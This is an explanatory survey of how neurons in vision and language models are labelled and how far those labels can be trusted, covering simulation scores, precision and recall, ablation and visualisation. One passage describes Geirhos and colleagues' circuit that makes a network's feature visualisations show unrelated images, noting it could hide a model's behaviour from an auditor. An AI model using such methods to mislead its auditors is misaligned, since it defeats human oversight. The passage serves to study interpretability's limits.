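The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT 4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical explanation: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

The fourth step is called simulation. The predictions are numbers from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 assigns a probability to each of them, so the simulated activation at token t is the average

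sₜ = 0 × pₜ(0) + 1 × pₜ(1) + … + 10 × pₜ(10)

where pₜ(n) is the probability of the number n. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means that the explanation was no help. Since correlation ignores scale, an explanation can score 1 even if every prediction is half the size it should be.

Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* gives a count of 5,203, or 1.7%, for a lower threshold of 0.7. Cammarata tries to overturn this 1.7% figure in a 2026 essay. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 writing the explanations and the weaker GPT-3.5 simulating, the average score was 0.12.

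A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 failed to find one, or that the simulator couldn't use the one GPT-4 found. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's, so at least some of the low scores came from the method. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, where labels would be most useful.

The explanations describe only what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might raise the chance that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same label would fit both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examines both this gap and the accuracy of the labels, which a later section covers.

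Lee and colleagues found that the format of the evidence matters too. In the original format, an activation follows every token, which breaks up the text and makes it four times as long. They replaced this with the plain passage followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. The new format raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

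Their results also show that a poor label can look convincing. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 while viewing the activations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. GPT-4's explanations in the original format averaged 4.4. For neurons chosen in the same way, such explanations had an average simulation score of only 0.23, though the simulator's weakness may account for part of the gap.

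### Training models to write labels

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, scaled up this procedure to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. They took passages from chat logs as well as web pages, since a chat model may have neurons that respond only to conversation.

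The main change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each neuron, a language model saw between 10 and 20 passages with the strongly activating words marked, and wrote 25 descriptions from different selections. A second model, trained specially to simulate activations, scored every description on passages that the first had not seen: 20 that activated the neuron strongly and 5 chosen at random. For one neuron in the last layer, five of the candidates and their scores were:

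| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

All five descriptions came from the same neuron's top passages. If the model had written only one, the neuron might well have seemed to have no clear meaning.

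Choi and colleagues also trained the describing model on the best descriptions from earlier rounds, so it would produce good ones more often. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all the neurons in the model being labelled. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. This is fair evidence that the automatic labels are about as good as human ones, but not that they are better, because only the automatic process selected descriptions for a high simulation score.

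The 0.61 also isn't comparable to the 0.12 that Lee and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL. It comes from a different model and was scored by a trained simulator, and four fifths of the test passages strongly activate the neuron. Choi and colleagues report that some behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

### Near misses

The research group EleutherAI discusses how labels go wrong using the example of a neuron that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A language model that is given only the top passages may label the neuron "the word 'stop'", since they all contain it. This is too broad, because the neuron doesn't fire on "bus stop". If the top five passages all happen to contain "don't stop", the model may instead write "the phrase 'don't stop'", which is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

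Testing on random passages rarely shows that the broad label is wrong. Few random passages contain "stop", so a simulator that predicts activity at every "stop" will make few errors. A single near miss, meaning an input that resembles the top examples but doesn't activate the neuron, is enough to show the problem, such as a passage about a bus stop. Showing that the narrow label is wrong takes an input that the label excludes but that does activate the neuron.

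Bills and colleagues noticed that their explanations tended to be too broad. To correct this, they asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran those through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation using the resulting activations. This raised the scores.

Agents take the idea further by running a series of experiments. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes one called MAIA, which proposes inputs, reads the neuron's activations and uses the results to decide what to try next. For example, an agent could separate "spider" from "spider's web" by testing a picture of a web with no spider, even if the dataset contains none. An agent can therefore correct labels in both directions, but only for the alternatives it comes up with. It also needs many model calls per neuron, which Choi and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing a simpler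 method. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to address the problem that a single description tends to become vague when it has to cover several things a neuron responds to.

Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, looks for near misses in an existing dataset instead. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, take the 30 images that activate a unit most strongly. They pair each with the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. These pairs help in two ways. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can look at both groups and propose labels for what is in the first but not the second. And when CLIP chooses between labels, the method can subtract what the two images have in common. If **p** is the CLIP vector of a strongly activating image and **n** the vector of its near miss, each of length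 1, the adjusted vector is

**v** = **p** − γ (**p** · **n**) **n**

The number γ sets how much of **p**'s component along **n** the method subtracts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The method averages the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and picks the label whose vector best matches the average.

For one unit, nearly all the top images showed spiders, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The near misses contained insects and spiders but no webs. After the subtraction, the label became "spider web", and pictures of webs did activate the unit more strongly. This unit belongs to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, but the labelling works the same way for ordinary neurons.

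To compare methods, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of each label and measured the unit's average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on real pictures. The table gives the results for 200 units from each of two image networks and two autoencoders. Every method's labels came from the same word list, and CSP was used at full strength (γ = 1). CSP extends SemanticLens, which does not use near misses.

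| | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | Autoencoder 1 (Top-K) | Autoencoder 2 (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 37.1 | 34.4 | 57.2 | 34.7 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 36.2 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| Linear Explanations | 34.6 | 31.0 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| SemanticLens | 35.3 | 28.2 | 50.4 | 29.0 |

CSP did best on all four. Its lead is statistically significant when the units are pooled, but it beats CLIP-Dissect by only one to four points. Better candidate labels helped at least as much in the image networks. Adding labels that a vision-language model wrote after seeing the near misses raised CSP's result for ResNet-50 from 34.4 to 41.2.

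This test catches labels that are too broad better than labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all palm trees but its label names only one species, pictures of that species will still activate it. Measuring the correlation between a unit's activations and how well real images match its label should penalise both kinds of error. Linear Explanations scored highest on this measure, with 0.28 against 0.24 for CSP. Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations fits its labels to something very close to this measure, which gives it an advantage.

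Subtracting too much can also spoil a good label. For a unit that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals in similar surroundings. CSP at full strength removed most of what made the images look like animals and returned "elephant tree", a kind of plant. At half strength, it returned "African elephant".

The same problem appeared in a case study on melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers used a dataset of about 25,000 images to label 64 autoencoder units from a model that analyses close-up photographs of skin. When the methods could choose only from eight diagnoses, CSP at full strength came last, with a correlation of 0.12. The strongly activating images and their near misses were so alike that the subtraction removed much of the useful information. After the researchers added labels that GPT-5.2 had written from both groups of images, CSP at half strength came first with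 0.25, ahead of CLIP-Dissect with 0.23. With only 64 units, that difference is about the size of the statistical error.

The benefit was clearest in individual labels. Several methods labelled one unit "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The near misses were also photographs of this kind, so the type of photograph couldn't be what activated the unit. CSP labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks". No dermatologist assessed the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues say that experts would need to judge whether they are useful in practice.

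## When a label is faithful

Labels can be too broad or too narrow. For example, "stop" is too broad a label for the neuron that fires on that word only after "don't" or "won't". Judging how far to trust a label requires knowing how often the neuron fails to fire on inputs that fit the label, and how often it fires on inputs that don't. Many published scores measure only one of these errors.

### Too broad or too narrow

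Suppose a neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 images, and someone labels it "dog". The label fits 1,000 of the images, and the neuron fires on 180 of those. Two fractions measure the two errors:

precision = images that fit the label and activate the neuron / images that fit the label = 180/1,000 = 0.18

recall = images that fit the label and activate the neuron / images that activate the neuron = 180/200 = 0.9

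"Dog" has low precision because it is too broad: 820 dogs leave the neuron silent. "Dalmatian" fits only 50 images, all of which activate the neuron, so its precision is 1. But it is too narrow. It leaves 150 firings unexplained, and its recall is only 50/200 = 0.25. The F1 score combines the two fractions and is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

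The table adds a third label that comes closer to the truth.

| Label | Images that fit | Of these, images that activate the neuron | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,000 | 180 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Dalmatian | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Black-and-white dog | 220 | 170 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Recall alone ranks "dog" first, but a label as uninformative as "picture" would score even higher, with a perfect 1. Precision alone ranks "Dalmatian" first, and "Dalmatian puppy" would tie with it. Of the three measures, only F1 ranks "black-and-white dog" first.

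A single F1 score still doesn't show which kind of error a label makes. Someone who guesses that the picture shows a dog because the neuron fired will be right 90% of the time, but someone who expects the neuron to fire because the picture shows a dog will be right only 18% of the time.

Precision and recall here measure how well a label predicts its neuron's activity. They swap if we instead measure how well the neuron detects the concept. In 2014, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used "precision" in this second sense, to measure what share of the images that most strongly activate a neuron fit its label, so their precision is a form of recall here.

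### Scores that miss one kind of error

Nearly every method of scoring a label compares the neuron's activation on each input with whether the label fits that input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this similarity to put 18 metrics and 19 earlier studies into a common framework. The studies differ in their metric, their inputs, who or what decides whether a label fits, and whether they compare whole inputs or single pixels and tokens.

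They then tested the metrics themselves. They started with a correct label and damaged it in one of two ways:

- In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that the label fits, which makes the label too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the label fitted twice as many, which makes it too broad.

A sound metric should give the damaged label a lower score. The researchers tested this on vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. The table shows how often the score fell for real units in eight settings.

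| Metric | Missing labels test | Extra labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as INVERT calculates it | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Five metrics passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Network Dissection uses IoU, though with a permissive cut-off. INVERT's AUC failed, which is consistent with the method's tendency to choose narrow labels. Perhaps the most common check, asking people whether a label suits the images that activate a neuron most strongly, measures only recall.

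Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. In the dog example, predicting that the neuron never fires would be correct for 98% of the images, while using the label "dog" to predict when it fires is correct for only 91.6%. Accuracy depends mostly on the thousands of images that neither fit the label nor activate the neuron. In the simulations, every metric except recall could detect extra labels when the neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs.

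Correlation can show that a label is too broad if the inputs are a representative sample. It fails to do so when half of the inputs are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, as in OpenAI's simulation score. Oversampling these inputs makes correlation behave more like recall, which doesn't penalize a label for covering inputs that don't activate the neuron. A high simulation score is therefore weak evidence that a label isn't too broad.

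The damaged labels are artificial, since real labels don't go wrong at random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced a concept with a real broader category. They also tested how well each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision scored almost as high as F1 although it had failed a test, so a one-sided metric can still be useful for choosing a label from a list, but it is much less useful for deciding whether that label is good enough to rely on.

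Even a metric that passes both tests can give a misleading score if the test material reveals the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had labelled. In OpenAI's files, the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly come first. A prediction that ignores the label and simply assumes high activation throughout those five passages and none elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels, averaged 0.160.

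GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this trick. But the comparison shows that much of a score of 0.16, or even 0.23, can come from knowing which passages are active without knowing which words in them matter, so we can learn little about a label from such a score.

Chen found a similar leak in a test for sparse autoencoder units, in which a language model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether they fit the label. The software marked more words in passages where the unit was inactive. A rule that counted the marks, given the number in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. When Chen equalized the number of marks, the rule did no better than chance, but the one original scorer that Chen could rerun did as well as before. That model had apparently relied on the labels in the original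 test too. Chen doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong.

A simple safeguard is to swap the labels between neurons and score them again. On the same 400 neurons, a newer simulator called Jev averaged 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with swapped ones, so nearly all of its score depended on having the right label.

### What a guarantee covers

Every label is scored on a sample of inputs, where it might match the neuron by luck. The risk grows with the number of candidate labels, because each one is another chance for a lucky match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that labelling a neuron is the reverse of training a network. Training starts with a concept, such as "cat", and searches for a network that matches it on sample data, whereas labelling starts with a neuron and searches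 for a concept that matches it. The existing mathematical limits on how far a trained network's performance can fall on new data therefore apply to labels too.

For accuracy, the argument begins with a standard result about averages, which limits how far the measured score of one label is likely to be from its true score. To cover a whole list, they divide the permitted risk of error, δ, equally among its |C| concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score then lies within

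r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of the true one, where n is the number of inputs. With Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts, 10,000 images and a 5% risk, r is about 0.023. The winning label could have gained that much by luck while the best label lost as much, so the winner's true score is at most 2r, or 0.046, below the best on the list. Lengthening the list to 20,000 words raises r only to 0.026, because the number of concepts enters through a logarithm.

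For IoU, n counts only the images that fit the label or activate the neuron, which makes the guarantee much weaker. There are 200 such images for "Dalmatian", and r is about 0.16. "Dalmatian" has an IoU of 0.25 and "dog" 0.18, so the guarantee can't establish which of them is really better, even with 10,000 images. Precision is hard to estimate for rare concepts for the same reason: if a concept appears in one image in a thousand, 10,000 images contain only about ten examples of it. (Yan and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round.)

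Accuracy needed the fewest images in the simulations, but it had also failed both of the earlier tests. This kind of guarantee ensures only that a score is close to its true value, so the score may still measure the wrong thing.

The guarantee also doesn't cover concepts that are missing from the list, such as the Chinese text that INVERT at first mislabelled. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to markings used by one hospital. If the list left those markings out, the guarantee would still hold even though the label was wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the sample comes from the same source as the inputs the label will later be used to explain.

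Their second method measures how much a label depends on the particular images in the sample. The procedure, called Bootstrap Explanation, has four steps:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original images at random, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the neuron using this dataset.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
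4. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The result is a set of candidate concepts. Any concept outside the set won at most five runs. If the right concept had a 20% chance of winning each run, and the runs were independent, the probability of it winning five or fewer would be about 1 in 50,000. With a 10% chance per run, the probability would be about 6%. Yan and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to put a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept.

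The limit holds only if the right concept is on the list and its true score beats every other concept's by some margin. Nobody can observe that margin directly, so users can't read off the coverage for a given neuron. The proof also assumes the runs are independent, though they all reuse the same images. If the original collection is unrepresentative, all 100 runs may be wrong in the same way.

The sets are still a useful measure of uncertainty. On average, ResNet-50 neurons received their most frequent label in 79% of runs with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. Covering 90% of runs took about two labels per neuron with Network Dissection and three with CLIP-Dissect. On a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection's most frequent label appeared in only 28% of runs, and covering 90% took seven labels. Publishing one label for such a neuron leaves out most of what the method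 found. However, stable labels aren't necessarily correct, since a method that labelled every neuron "sky" would be perfectly stable.

### The same neuron on different data

Resampling one collection of text can't show whether a label would fit another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested BERT, a language model from Google, on four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, the strongest described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these three collections could have written a confident label that the other two would have contradicted.

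The researchers then looked at 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly, and both found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sets of ten random sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and sentences from the same collection share a region. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and have something in common, even if the direction has no single meaning. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others, which added to the illusion.

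Some neurons' meanings stayed the same when the data changed. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in each collection, and of 1.9% in all four collections, a small share but far above chance.

These "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, they have no nonlinear function of their own, which may be why random directions seemed just as meaningful, showing a pattern in 82% of cases. So the study is weak evidence against labelling MLP neurons. Its warning about data still applies to them, because their labels also usually come from the examples that activate them most strongly in whatever text the researcher used.

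In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues reported that a model given their neuron descriptions could tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy "vs random text". The comparison with random text makes this easier than it sounds. In a test with equal numbers of firing and random images, the label "dog" from the earlier example would be right about 90% of the time, even though the neuron ignores 82% of dogs. The descriptions also passed harder tests. For example, they could be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that some text that fits a description activates the neuron strongly, but not that most such text does.

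In reply, testingthewaters argued that everything depends on which prompts and documents the researchers used, since a theory proves itself on unfamiliar cases. The post suggests several kinds of input to try:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that training has given special weight
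- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training

It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that people should learn more from an explanation of a model's behaviour than they could from reading the prompt. The post has no new data, so it leaves open whether the descriptions would fail on such inputs.

### Pictures that no camera took

Researchers can also create inputs for a neuron instead of searching for them. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The result is often a striking picture of, say, feathers or eyes, which makes it a tempting label for the neuron.

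Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such a picture can have nothing to do with what the unit normally does. They added a small circuit to the image network Inception-V1. The circuit includes a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during visualisation. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the signal of a unit that responds to feathers. Otherwise, it passes on the signal of a unit that responds to doughnuts. The circuit's output unit therefore responds to feathers in every ordinary use, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

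The first method worked on the whole last layer, and could even make its units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor.

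Most networks contain no such trap, so the researchers also tested an unaltered one, Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for visualisations resembled those for matching photographs no more than the activations for unrelated photographs did. The resemblance increased only in the last third. The researchers checked one visualisation method and only visualised units in the last layer, so other methods or layers might do better.

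Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing its highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them doesn't guarantee better predictions for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint between the two activations. This is because many different functions share the same two extremes but differ everywhere else.

This is a worst-case result, and visualisations may be more reliable for the functions that training produces. It still explains why visualisations are safer as a source of hypotheses than as evidence for them, and Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using them this way. The same caution applies to labels based on a few of the natural inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

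### Testing GPT-4's most confident labels

The most direct way to test a label is to count how many inputs that fit it fail to activate the neuron, and how many inputs that activate the neuron don't fit it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on OpenAI's labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their sample favoured the labels, since they chose 300 at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which by their count were the best 0.6%.

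To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (recall), giving an F1 of 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Labels assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried information.

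Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This lowers the measured recall, because the labels describe strong activations and the test also includes weak ones. It also raises the measured precision, since even a weak response to a day of the week counted as a success.

A label can have these errors and still get a high simulation score, because random passages seldom contain near misses. OpenAI's test uses five of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and only five random ones. If one passage in a thousand would expose a mistake, the five random passages will include such a passage about 0.5% of the time.

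Some errors come from vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Another label, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Two people who agree on when a neuron fires could still give such a label quite different precision.

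Researchers increasingly write inputs to fit a label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a recent version of this method, which checks whether the neuron responds to those inputs. Such inputs test only precision, as do the generated pictures in the comparison of CSP with other methods, so Huang and colleagues also needed the second search.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation on this sentence with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran swaps of this kind on groups of neurons, using tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely their activations followed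 the relevant words.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but much worse than choosing by activation. Choosing by activation had large effects, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, and choosing by label had mostly missed them. Even then, the effect came from hundreds of neurons together. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer in the expected way.

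## Whether a neuron does what its label says

A label can perfectly predict when a neuron fires without describing how the neuron affects the network's output. Suppose a network that classifies scenes has a neuron that fires on trees. "Tree" correctly describes what makes it fire, whatever its outgoing weights are. On a photograph of a park, the neuron's activation is 6. The last layer multiplies this activation by the neuron's weight for each class and adds the result to that class's score. If the weight for "park" is 0.5, the neuron adds 3 points to the park score. If that weight is 0, the neuron doesn't affect the park score. If the weight for "office" is −0.5, the neuron subtracts 3 points from the office score.

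A neuron in an earlier layer affects the output through many other neurons, so nobody can read its effect off a single weight. Bau and colleagues asked whether a tree neuron's activity merely correlates with trees or helps determine how the network classifies scenes. Answering that requires changing the neuron's activity and observing the output.

### Switching a neuron off

The usual method is ablation. A researcher measures the network's performance, fixes one neuron's activation at the same value for every input, and measures again without retraining. The loss in performance is an estimate of how much the network relies on that neuron.

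The result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose the activation always lies between 9 and 11. Later neurons have adapted to a value near 10, so setting the activation to zero would disrupt them even if the variation between 9 and 11 had no effect. Using the neuron's average would avoid this problem.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also be a worse choice than replacing it with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As the researchers ablated more neurons, using averages did significantly more damage than using zeros. A likely reason is that many of these neurons output zero most of the time, so their average is a weak activation that they seldom produce. Some researchers instead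 use the neuron's activation from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with their swaps.

Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. If two neurons both detect trees and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the network needs neither. Morcos and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step. They scrambled the labels of handwritten digits so that the networks could only memorise them. The networks lost little accuracy on their training images until the share of ablated neurons passed the dropout fraction, and then got worse quickly. We would expect this if training had made just enough copies of the information to survive dropout.

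How much a network depends on individual neurons also varies with how well it has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 images. Removing neurons harmed the five that did best on new images less than the five that did worst. Removing one neuron may therefore reveal less in networks that work better.

Other neurons can also compensate for the missing one. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 on a picture of a tree, and a later neuron B receives the same tree signal but subtracts A's activation:

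B = ReLU(5 − A) = ReLU(5 − 5) = 0

Suppose the score for "forest" is A + B, where A is 5 and B is 0. If setting A to zero raises B to 5, the score stays the same. This ablation shows that the network can do without A, but not that the intact network doesn't use A. So when the replacement value is sensible, a large effect is stronger evidence that a neuron matters than a small effect is that it doesn't.

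### Selective neurons and important neurons

If labels identified the neurons a network relies on, one might expect removing the most selective neurons to do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each neuron's class selectivity with the CCMAS formula, which here compares the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most with its mean activation for all other classes. They then ablated neurons one at a time and recorded the increase in test loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers.

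Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative relationship came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also captures information a neuron carries about several classes.

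Two years later, Bau and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an existing VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they set each neuron to zero in turn and ranked the neurons by how much this reduced the network's ability to tell that scene from all others. They ranked the neurons on training images and ran the final test on new ones, so a neuron could not look important just by luck.

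The four most important neurons for recognizing "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the snow neuron alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%, according to Feucht and Bau. Removing all four reduced that accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing gives 50%, so removing less than 1% of the layer eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over chance. The table shows the results of removing the top 20 neurons, or all the neurons except those 20.

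| Neurons left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes show the same pattern as ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 neurons for each scene, accuracy on that scene fell to an average of 53.0%, but keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of just 3.6%.

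The two studies are compatible, partly because they measured different kinds of damage. Morcos and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy over all classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even if removing a neuron completely ruined one class, overall accuracy would fall by at most about 0.1 percentage points. By that standard, the neurons for ski resorts hardly matter either, since removing 20 of them lowered accuracy over all scenes by only 0.7 points. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where ruining one of the ten classes could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points. Redundancy may be a better explanation there.

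The two groups also chose their neurons differently. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective neurons were important, whereas Bau and colleagues picked out important neurons and found that they had sensible labels. A network's important neurons could all have sensible labels even if hundreds of unimportant ones did too.

A neuron can be selective for a concept without being selective for a class. A snow neuron might help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, and would then have a low class selectivity score even if it fired only on snow. Morcos and colleagues note that they tested only classes and that their result may not extend to other features. In VGG-16, neurons that were important for many scenes matched their concepts more closely than those important for one scene or none, so a close match with a concept is some evidence that a neuron matters. The ski resort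 figures also suggest that important neurons help the network recognise several scenes. One scene out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of overall accuracy, so most of the 0.7-point loss must have come from other scenes.

Bau and colleagues found further support for the ablation results in adversarial attacks, which alter a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons fell, while neurons for beds, heads and sofas became active where the picture showed none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class or the false one. Unlike ablation, this test did not fix any neuron at an artificial value.

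None of this proves that "snow" is the right name for what the neuron contributes. Removing a neuron that responds to any white ground, including sand and salt flats, would also make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts. A stricter test of the label would compare how much removing the neuron reduces recognition of ski resorts photographed with and without snow.

### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

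In a language model, a neuron's effect can be quite different from what makes it fire. Geva and colleagues showed that one vector of weights determines when an MLP neuron fires and another determines what it adds to the residual stream. An input-centric label describes the text that activates the neuron, while an output-centric label describes how its activation changes the model's output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that needs both an input label, for what makes it fire, and an output label, for what it makes the model write. The unit fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model produce text about war. Someone with only the input label would expect amplification to produce more business text, while someone with only the output label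 would expect the unit to fire on battles. Together, the labels suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested two ways of writing output-centric labels. The cheaper one, VocabProj, reads the unit's output vector as if it were the model's final vector. If **v** is the output vector and W the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token, the scores are

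**s** = W · LayerNorm(**v**)

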